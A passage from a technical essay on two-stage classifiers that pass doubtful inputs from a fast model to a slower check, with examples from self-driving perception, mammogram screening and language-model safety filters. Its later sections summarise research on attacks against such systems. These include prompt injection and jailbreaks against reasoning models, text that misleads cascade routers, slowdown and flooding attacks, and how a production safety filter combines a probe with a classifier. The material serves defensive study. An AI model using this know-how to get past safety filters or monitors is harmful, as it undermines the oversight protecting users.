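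The images were tiny and the study reports no repeated training runs, so the numbers will not carry over to a car's camera. But the tendency also appears with natural changes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) includes a test on cancer-detection images from a different hospital system than the one that supplied the training data, and reports that selection by confidence falls further behind ideal selection as the inputs move further from the training data.

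### When the model beneath a filter changes

A content filter may classify a language model's embedding of a text instead of the text. Updating the language model changes the embeddings, so the filter receives unfamiliar inputs even if users write as before.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of news-site comments, half of them toxic, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. The AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had confidence above 0.8.

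The classifier can remain confident when it is wrong because the noise can change a score's sign without bringing the score closer to zero. Suppose the classifier labels a comment toxic if its score is above zero, and is more confident the further the score is from zero. If noise turns a score of +2 into −3, the label becomes wrong and the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.95.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a turn of about one degree in the embedding's direction. Their formula for random noise implies far more. Each embedding has a length of 1 and consists of 896 numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each number has a total length of about

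$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6,$$

which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The 72% is also doubtful, since the paper's other figures (38.4% of all test comments confidently wrong, 51.7% accuracy) imply about 79%. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the drift in real updates as unknown. The experiment is therefore good evidence that confidence can stay high while a classifier collapses, and weak evidence that a routine update would cause the collapse.

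Their advice to retrain the classifier and test it on labelled data after every update is sensible anyway. It would also apply to the probes in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, which read a language model's internal activations.

### Looking for unfamiliar inputs directly

A novelty detector estimates how much an input differs from the training data and triggers a hand-over when that estimate exceeds its own threshold, however confident the classifier is. AESOP's anomaly score works this way. Another kind of novelty detector compresses and reconstructs an image with a network trained on familiar images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

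Suppose a detector flags 80% of the scooter images and 5% of the familiar ones. If the slow stage labels every scooter image correctly, the 400 confident errors fall to 80. But the detector also sends the slow stage about 47,500 familiar images that the system would otherwise have accepted, nearly doubling its load. The fast classifier was right on almost all of these, so if the slow stage gets more than about 0.7% of them wrong, it adds more errors than the detector prevents. A safer design would let the slow stage overturn a confident answer only on strong evidence.

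Novelty is also a worse guide to ordinary mistakes than confidence is. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared ways of detecting its errors on familiar images. The AUROC was 0.92 for confidence and 0.82 for distance from the typical features of the predicted class. A score that combined distance with two measures of confidence reached 0.88, less than confidence alone. Distance may still be valuable for unfamiliar images, which the test did not include, but the result is a reason to give confidence and distance separate thresholds instead of merging them into one score.

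A novelty detector can miss a classifier's error because the image looks ordinary, as one of a person pushing a bicycle might. Some detectors model the probability of an image, and Hein and colleagues cite reports that such models can assign high probability to images unlike any they learned from. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) consider it prudent to use novelty detectors but think they add little assurance, because changing a few pixels can often defeat them.

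#### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This helps only if the networks give different outputs for an unfamiliar input, and Jha and colleagues see no reason to assume that the networks fail independently.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that ensembles improved the ranking of inputs but temperature scaling did not. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, neither ensembles nor temperature scaling could offset the damage from corrupted images. A third method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. An ensemble also takes more computing time, which a fast stage may not have.

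#### The object normaliser

In Salay and Czarnecki's design, the main defence against unusual viewing conditions is the object normaliser, a network that standardises each picture before classification. One way to build it is with inverse graphics. Ordinary computer graphics produces an image from an object's shape, the lighting and the camera position. Inverse graphics estimates the shape from the image, and the system can then show that shape to the classifier in a standard pose and light.

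If the normaliser works, the classifier receives similar images for a cyclist seen from behind at dusk and a cyclist seen from the side at noon. It then needs fewer training examples and receives fewer unfamiliar views. But the normaliser can't restore information the camera didn't record. Salay and Czarnecki note that fading light removes information until nobody could recognise the object, so they require the system to cope only with conditions that people can handle.

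They also expect tests of the normaliser to remain valid when the inputs change, because the concept of an object is so basic. This seems too optimistic, since the normaliser would probably be a neural network trained on images, and an unfamiliar image could make it fail too. It might turn a strange vehicle into a clean picture of an ordinary one, removing the features that should have raised doubt. Even a perfect normaliser would leave the scooter riders unfamiliar, because the type of vehicle is new.

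Salay and Czarnecki call the fast detection of novel inputs "a key limitation" of their design, so the design has no proven way to trigger the slow stage on such inputs. They also have yet to confirm that the slow stage can correct the fast one accurately enough when the input is novel.

### Errors that cause no surprise

Jha and colleagues propose a trigger that doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. The system keeps a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what each sensor will detect next. A small prediction error leads to a small update, but a large one counts as a surprise, which a slower reasoning level investigates.

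Suppose a car follows a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. From a distance, the classifier labels it a van. As the car gets closer and the painting becomes clear, the label changes to "bicycle", perhaps with high confidence. The model predicted a van, so the change is a surprise. The slow level can then use the fact that bicycles are not allowed on this road to keep the label "van". The method can also detect an overturned lorry that the classifier doesn't recognise, because the lorry hides objects that the model predicted would remain visible.

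Checking predictions against sensor readings fails when the mistake is consistent. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that cannot detect red cars. Its sensors report none, so its model contains none and predicts that the sensors will detect none. The readings match the prediction until the car hits a red car. A classifier that consistently labels a scooter rider as a pedestrian could cause a similar problem, at least until the rider moves too fast for someone on foot.

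Jha and colleagues want engineers to remove such systematic faults before release. A simulator generates a world whose contents are known, the perception software processes the simulated images, and a program compares the software's model of the world with the original. They suggest that a few million simulated miles might be enough because these faults affect many inputs. The comparison would reveal blindness to red cars if the simulator includes them, but it can't reveal blindness to a type of vehicle that the simulator's designers left out. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

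### Random audits of accepted answers

Confident errors by the fast classifier go unnoticed during operation because nothing checks them. The slow stage receives only low-confidence inputs, so its records contain no information about the high-confidence ones. Users of a content filter may eventually complain about some of its errors, but those complaints are not a random sample.

Audits that start only after an alarm leave the same gap. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which studies safety classifiers under changing attacks, notes that without an alarm there are no audits or labels, so nobody can confirm that a change was harmless.

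The remedy is to also send a random share of accepted inputs to the slow stage for an audit. The selection must ignore confidence, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.9999 is as likely to be audited as one with 0.951. An audit can wait until the slow stage is idle, since the system has already acted on the fast answer.

In the earlier example, the system accepts 950,000 answers, so a 1% audit checks 9,500. If the audit finds no errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3 in 10,000, or roughly 300 errors among all the accepted answers.

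This bound assumes that the slow stage recognises every error it sees. If it recognises only a share $q$, the chance that $n$ audits reveal nothing is $(1 - rq)^n$, and the bound becomes

$$r \lesssim \frac{3}{nq}.$$

In the earlier table, when the two stages' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the slow stage corrected about half of the fast classifier's mistakes. At that rate, the bound would double to about 6 in 10,000. For an error that both stages always make, $q$ is zero and the audit gives no bound. Engineers should therefore estimate $q$ by having people check a sample of the audited images, including some on which the stages agree.

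The slow stage will also dispute some correct answers. If it does so in 1% of audits, people must examine about 95 disputes to find the real errors. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) measured how many more sessions a test needs when the judge is imperfect. The judge was a language model that labelled an AI system's sessions as successes or failures with 81.56% accuracy. With perfect labels, the test needed 3,045 sessions to reach a given stopping point. Two methods that combined the model's labels with some verified ones needed 6,291 and 8,943.

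The audited inputs have to come from actual operation. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) describes design work in which a model scores many candidates and the designers use the best-scoring one. A guarantee that held for randomly chosen candidates failed in up to 99% of deployments because it did not account for this selection. An acceptance threshold also selects its inputs, so a fresh audit of accepted answers is more informative than another test on the original data.

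A uniform 1% audit samples too few images of rare conditions. If 100 of the 950,000 accepted images show heavy snow, the audit will include about one of them. Engineers can audit snow, night driving or the first days after a software update at a higher rate, as long as they choose images randomly within each group and weight the results when they calculate the overall error rate.

Audits find errors only after the system has acted on them. If the classifier made 400 confident errors about scooter riders, a 1% audit would catch about four, with about a 2% chance of catching none. But on average about 100 such errors occur before the first is caught, and it takes about 300 to be 95% sure of catching at least one. That delay may be acceptable for a filter that lets through rude comments, but for a car, engineers would have to run most of these audits on recorded drives, before the classifier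 controls the brakes.

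## Deliberate attacks on the classifier and on the hand-over

The scooter riders get confident wrong labels by accident, but an attacker can search for such errors on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier err. Someone who attacks a two-stage system can have one of three aims:

- a confident wrong answer from the fast classifier, which the system accepts without a hand-over
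- a wrong answer from both stages, so that a hand-over does not help
- so many hand-overs that the slow stage cannot keep up

### Confident errors and forced hand-overs

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked early-exit networks, which stop computing once an exit is confident enough. Their efficacy score is close to 1 if most images leave at the earliest exits and 0 if none leaves early. On clean CIFAR-10 images, one network had an efficacy of 0.77 and an accuracy of 89%. An attack designed to cause errors cut the accuracy to 10% and raised the efficacy to 0.85. The network stopped sooner than before because its early exits had become confident in the wrong class. An attack designed to cause delay pushed the early exits towards equal probabilities for all classes, and the efficacy fell to 0.01.

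Language models show the same contrast. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, studied systems in which a small model answers first and a decision module chooses whether to accept the answer or pass the question to a large model. Their attack adds a string of text to each question. A setting controls how many of the small model's wrong answers the attack tries to pass on to the large model. These are the results on a set of headlines:

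| Attack | Accuracy | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.4 |
| Pass on none of the wrong answers | 23% | 7.3 |
| Pass on 20% of them | 41% | 14.6 |
| Pass on all of them | 63% | 22.5 |

The attack that reduced accuracy the most also cut the cost by almost half. Operators who watch only for rising costs would therefore miss it, or even mistake its effect for an improvement. The largest fall in accuracy that Sun and colleagues report, 84.6%, is relative. A drop from 78% to 12%, for example, would be a fall of that size.

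A two-stage system can do much worse under attack than its slow stage would alone. On inputs that the system hands over, the two give the same answer, so they differ only on accepted inputs:

$$\text{extra errors} = c \times (r - u),$$

where $c$ and $r$ are the coverage and the accepted-error rate, as before, and $u$ is the error rate that the slow stage would have had on the accepted inputs. An attacker can increase the total by raising $c$ or by widening the gap between $r$ and $u$. In one test, an attack reduced a system's accuracy from 78% to 21%, although the large model alone still answered 63% of the attacked questions correctly. The decision module had been right 86.5% of the time before the attack and was right 18% of the time under it.

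Sun and colleagues also conclude that, even without an attack, such a system makes more errors than its strongest model, provided that $r$ is larger than $u$, which they call a mild condition. Their results include an exception, since this system scored 78% on clean questions and its large model scored 76%.

In that test the attackers knew every detail of the models. When Sun and colleagues reused the added text on systems built from commercial models, which they could not inspect, accuracy fell from 91–94% to about 75%. The large models on their own stayed at 87–89%.

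### Why a reject option adds little protection

An obvious defence is to detect altered inputs and reject them or hand them over. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors and bypassed all of them. Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect this.

Suppose that a classifier $D$ can reject inputs, and let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs, for example as the largest change in any pixel. $D$ is robust at distance $e$ on a clean input $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label and, for every altered version within $e$, either gives the right label or rejects. From $D$, Tramèr builds a classifier that almost never needs to guess and is right on every altered version within $e/2$. Given an altered input $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

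1. Run $D$ on $\hat{x}$. If $D$ accepts, use its label.
2. If $D$ rejects, search within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any point $x'$ that $D$ accepts, and use the label of $x'$. If there is no such point, guess.

To see why this works, take any $\hat{x}$ within $e/2$ of $x$. If $D$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is right, because $D$ never mislabels anything within $e$ of $x$. If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, an accepted point must exist, because $x$ itself is within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find a different point $x'$, but

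$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e,$$

so $x'$ is also close enough to $x$ for its label to be right.

The argument holds for each clean input separately, so if $D$ is robust on 90% of inputs, the new classifier is robust on those inputs at half the distance. Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes follow the same logic, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

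Large claimed gains from rejection therefore deserve suspicion. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% implied that a classifier could reach 75% against changes half as large, where the best existing classifier achieved 30%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most developers had tested their detectors only against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

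Under the theorem, a fast, robust detector could exist even if no fast, robust classifier does, because the search in step 2 is usually far too slow to carry out. Tramèr argues that even the slow classifier implied by such a detector would be a surprise, since a shortage of training data, rather than of computing time, seems to limit robustness. The theorem also allows rejection to double the distance, and defences with mathematical guarantees come close to this. One classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% when each pixel can change by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255, and one detector has 37% at 8 steps. The theorem doesn't cover sticker attacks, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't obey the inequality in the proof. This gap is important for cars because putting a sticker on a road sign is easier than altering a camera's pixels.

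The definition of robustness also counts every rejected clean input as a failure. If a system rejects 40% of clean inputs, it is robust on at most 60%, and the theorem implies only that a modestly robust classifier exists. A two-stage system could therefore gain some protection by handing over far more inputs to the slow stage, which would need the capacity to handle them.

Sun and colleagues tested a filter that looks for unusually short tokens. At its strictest setting, it caught about 79% of the attacked headlines but also interfered with 45.5% of clean ones. Another filter, for abnormal text patterns, interfered with only 6.5% of clean headlines but caught about a quarter of the attacks. If the short-token filter triggered hand-overs at its strictest setting, it would overwhelm a slow stage sized for 5% of traffic even when nobody was attacking.

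### Whether a reasoning slow stage is harder to fool

An attack on both stages may seem much harder if the slow stage can reason about its input. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how long the models reasoned and gave them no special training against the attacks.

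In one set of tests, a model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried, for example, to make the model answer 42, either by filling the passage with misleading examples or by letting another model make up to 25 attempts. When the model reasoned more, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in many of these tests, and to zero in most tests where a web page contained hidden instructions. In a few tests, a little reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

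Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They succeeded at all five reasoning levels, but needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels differed little from one another.

Zaremba and colleagues found several exceptions:

- When the rules were ambiguous, attackers succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned, often by rewording a harmful request as an innocent one.
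- Some prompts made the model reason less, which left it easier to fool. Operators can detect this by watching for unusually short reasoning.
- Unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 smaller open models. When the reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Longer reasoning did not clearly help against openly harmful requests.

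The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. For one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning was free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing such content, regardless of the tokens before it, 16,000 tokens would introduce it about 80% of the time. Such content is harmless if the system uses only the final answer, but it can be dangerous if the slow stage calls other programs while it reasons, because a bad intermediate step may take effect before the model corrects it.

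#### Attacked images

Reasoning has helped less with images. The Attack-Bard set contains 200 pictures altered to fool other models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 had an error rate of 46% on these pictures, which fell only to 39% with the most reasoning tested. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a slow stage without access to it.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model's visual processing still works on the attacked picture. They compared models with different amounts of adversarial training (training on attacked examples). Each pair of figures gives the accuracy without and then with reasoning.

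| Model | Adversarial training | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |

The two large models chose among 1,000 classes and the others among 30, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable. On attacked pictures, reasoning produced a statistically significant improvement only in the two models with adversarial training. But it corrected a net 13 pictures for plain LLaVA and 19 for the lightly trained version, too small a difference to show that one benefits more than the other. Heavy adversarial training had a much clearer effect, raising accuracy on attacked pictures from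 38% to 62% without reasoning, although it lowered accuracy on clean ones by 7.5 points.

In one example, plain LLaVA described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a water bird, as an abstract image of a person swimming. When McDonald and colleagues gave this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. The heavily trained model described a black bird that might be a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning but the right one with more. If an attack corrupted the standardised picture that both stages of Salay and Czarnecki's design use, the second stage would also be working from bad input.

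### Measured slowdowns

Hong and colleagues also tested a split network, with a small first part on a local device and a larger second part on a remote server. The first part sends images it classifies with low confidence to the second, much as a fast classifier sends them to a slow one.

| Data set | Passed on, clean | Passed on, attacked | Average delay, clean | Average delay, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
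| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms |

On CIFAR-10 the average delay rose more than twentyfold. According to the paper's summary, the attack multiplies delay by 1.5 to 5, but based on the detailed results, this range appears to be the ratio of the added delay to the roughly 2 ms the attacker spends on each image.

These attackers had full knowledge of the network, and attackers with less knowledge did less damage. On a different network, an attacker with full knowledge lowered the efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01, while an attack based on only a tenth of the training data lowered it to 0.66. A single alteration that the attacker could reuse on every image lowered it to 0.62.

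An attack can slow the classifier without causing errors. One version of the attack reduced efficacy to 0.02 but left accuracy at 81%, so checking only the answers would reveal little. Adversarial training helped only partly. Training against ordinary attacks raised efficacy under a slowdown attack from 0.01 to about 0.33, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 89% to 72%. Training on slowdown examples alone raised efficacy to 0.44, but protected less against attacks that cause errors.

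More recent tests on language models found similar weaknesses. *RerouteGuard* (2026) covers routers, which choose between a cheap model and an expensive one before either has answered. On the two most vulnerable of four routers, attackers with partial knowledge of the system made the router choose the expensive model in close to 90% of attempts. Sun and colleagues measured increases of up to 148.9% in token cost and 108.9% in running time.

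### When the slow stage is full

Suppose a content filter receives 1,000 messages a minute and hands over 5% of them. Its slow stage can check 60 a minute, so it normally keeps up with the 50 it gets. An attacker then raises the hand-overs to 20% of traffic, or 200 a minute, of which 150 are the attacker's own messages. The backlog grows by 140 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,400 messages are waiting, and a new one waits about 23 minutes.

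A much smaller attack can already cause delays. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and random checking times, the average time from hand-over to answer is

$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}.$$

The average delay is 6 seconds with 50 hand-overs a minute and 60 seconds with 59. An attacker can therefore make the delay ten times as long by causing only nine extra hand-overs a minute, which is less than 1% of traffic.

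Inputs that make the slow stage reason for longer have the same effect. If the average check takes twice as long, the capacity falls from 60 to 30, and the normal 50 hand-overs exceed it. A time limit on each check prevents this, as long as the system uses the conservative default when the limit expires.

#### Accept, block or queue

In the larger attack, the slow stage can check 60 of the 200 messages. If it picks them at random, it checks 15 of the 50 ordinary doubtful messages each minute and leaves 35 unchecked. As in the earlier example, assume that the fast classifier is wrong on a third of doubtful inputs and the slow stage on 2%. The system then has three options for those 35 messages:

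| Policy | Undetected errors per minute | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the fast answer | About 12 | No visible delay |
| Block the message | 0 | 35 ordinary messages refused every minute, many of them harmless |
| Queue the message and hold it back | Fewer than 1, once checked | Waits of 23 minutes after ten minutes of attack, and still growing |

Without the attack, the slow stage would have checked all 50 doubtful messages and made about one error a minute. Accepting the fast answer during an overload therefore causes many more errors. It also lets an attacker flood the slow stage and then get a harmful message through if the fast classifier doubtfully labels it harmless. Blocking and queuing both prevent this, but the attacker can still deny the service to ordinary users. Queuing is safe only if the filter holds each message back until the slow stage has checked it, because publishing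 first and checking later effectively accepts the fast answer.

A fixed quota for hand-overs, like the one used by the comparison method in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, protects the slow stage from overload. But an attacker can fill the quota with very uncertain inputs and crowd out the ordinary doubtful ones. The system should therefore give inputs beyond the quota the conservative default rather than the fast answer.

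A car can't usefully queue an urgent case, because the answer would come too late, so it has to slow down or stop. An attacker who cannot make the car misread a pedestrian may therefore still be able to make it stop, and needless braking has its own dangers.

Engineers can limit the damage by giving each sender a quota. If nobody can cause more than one hand-over a minute, the attacker in the example needs 150 accounts. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs get past the early exits unusually often, and Sun and colleagues recommend monitoring for abnormal patterns of hand-over. These measures suit a content filter with registered users, but they do little for a car's camera, because there is no account linked to the person who put the sticker on the sign.

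## Results from medical screening and from language-model safety filters

Researchers have published large tests of two-stage recognition in both breast-cancer screening and language-model safety filtering. Nearly every case in both fields is harmless, so most of the savings come from skipping the second check when it isn't needed. The worst error is to miss one of the few cases that need a second check.

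### Two thresholds for a mammogram

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists are in short supply and read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a way to relieve one of the two readers. A neural network gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

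- Below the lower threshold, the network's label "normal" stands.
- Between the thresholds, the radiologist decides without seeing the network's opinion.
- Above the upper threshold, the radiologist also decides without a hint, but gets a warning after calling the mammogram normal.

The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in a tuning set scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of the normal mammograms scored below it. They tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

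| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Network alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Network and radiologist with two thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The network was worse than the average radiologist, but the two together did better than either alone, because the network decided only the cases on which it was confident and outperformed the radiologists on those, with an AUROC of 0.982. It correctly cleared 63.0% of the mammograms by itself. With another pair of thresholds, it cleared 73.8% and sensitivity hardly changed. With a different pair, it cleared 44.5%, and sensitivity rose by 6.1 percentage points while specificity fell by 2.4.

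The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every "normal" label and every warning. Its data included only cancers that screening had found, so the study could not show whether the network would also have missed the cancers that both original readers missed. The company Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

The same gap affects a Norwegian calculation. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimates the effect of leaving mammograms unread if software scored them 1 to 5 out of 10. Radiologists would have 55.4% less to read, and the programme would miss 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found, or one in about 3,700 unread mammograms. If scores of 6 and 7 also went unread, radiologists would have 70.8% less to read and the programme would miss 21 cancers, or one in about 3,400. These are accepted-error rates of roughly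 3 in 10,000, before counting any cancers that the radiologists had also missed. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that it is still unclear how to choose the threshold for leaving a mammogram unread.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

A screening programme eventually learns of many of the cancers it misses. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Cancer registries record these cases, so researchers can link them to the mammograms that readers had cleared. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive.

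Interval cancers are the closest thing screening has to a count of undetected errors, but the count includes tumours that readers could not have detected. Some grow so fast that they were not present at the screening, and others don't show on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37 (31.1%). The count also leaves out slow-growing tumours that one reader overlooked and another found at the next screening.

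Leaving interval cancers, the ones radiologists missed at screening, out of a test can hide most of a program's weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial program. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, almost unchanged from 45.0%.

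### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested software triage within Sweden's national programme by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The Transpara program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 got a single reading, and those that scored 10 got a double reading. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which readers were supposed to display only after first examining the mammogram themselves.

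In MASAI, at least one person read every mammogram. Those with low scores from the software had one reader instead of two, so the trial tests a lighter review rather than no review.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers and sensitivity. The other figures come from Hernström and colleagues.

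| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Only 7.2% of the women in this group had a score of 10.

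The trial mainly aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers would be at most 20% higher with AI support. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly met the limit of 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* made a similar claim. However, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

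The higher sensitivity also needs care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{338}{338 + 82} \approx 80.5\%, \qquad \frac{262}{262 + 93} \approx 73.8\%.$$

Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of tumours. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers were probably not about to cause symptoms. Finding them early may still have been valuable, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and the formula counts those as successes too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have mattered) or deaths from breast cancer.

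MASAI is good evidence that this method can replace standard double reading in a programme like Sweden's. It doesn't isolate the effect of the hand-over rule, because the readers also saw the AI's marks and scores. The trial used only one AI system and one make of X-ray machine.

### Readers who know the score

The score changes what a radiologist expects to see. Based on the Norwegian figures, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would find about one cancer a year among those scored 1 to 7, and someone who finds cancer that rarely may stop looking carefully.

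Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed the scores to the readers, hoping for a "beneficial bias" with fewer false alarms among low-risk women and fewer missed cancers among high-risk ones. The readers didn't follow the scores blindly. Their instructions were to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 38.9% of them. Overruling alarms doesn't show that readers would also catch a cancer that the software rated as low-risk. The trial gives indirect reassurance about this, because interval cancers did not increase even though most women had a single reader who knew that their score was low.

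In the laboratory study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than normal. With software support, their sensitivity fell by 7%, their specificity rose by 28%, and the average time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Without the software, they found a much larger share of the cancers than the original readers had in routine screening, but also raised many more false alarms. Expecting to see cancer probably explains part of that difference, so a test set with many cancers is a poor guide to how readers will treat a rare cancer in routine screening.

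Sánchez also reviews an experiment in which the accuracy of mammogram readers fell sharply when the software's suggestion was wrong. He treats it as a weak signal because the readings were simulated. In a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, doctors working without software found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they had got used to having it, and in 22.4% afterwards. Such a study can't rule out other causes. But if both effects are real, a human slow stage can start to share the fast stage's errors simply by working next to it. *Fail Fast, or Ask* assumed an expert who is always right, but the mammogram readers made mistakes.

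Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients that went further than MASAI by letting software diagnose retinal damage without a specialist checking its answers. The software's sensitivity was 87.2%, so it missed about one case in eight, and its specificity was 90.7%.

### Anthropic's two-stage filter

A safety filter checks what people ask a language model and what the model answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces two-stage filters back to Viola and Jones's face detector.

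*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the filter that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Missing a request for such help is much worse than wrongly refusing a harmless request, but wrongful refusals affect far more people because hardly anyone asks for help with these weapons.

The fast stage is a linear probe, similar to the one in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*. It computes a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations while the model is writing its answer. The score is a running average over recent tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to set off an alarm. If it passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer together with the question. The final score combines the two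 stages' logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

So the slow answer adjusts the fast one instead of replacing it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and that averaging the probe's score with a classifier's caught more harmful exchanges than either did alone. This fits the earlier point about shared errors, since a second stage helps more when it relies on different evidence.

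#### Where the saving comes from

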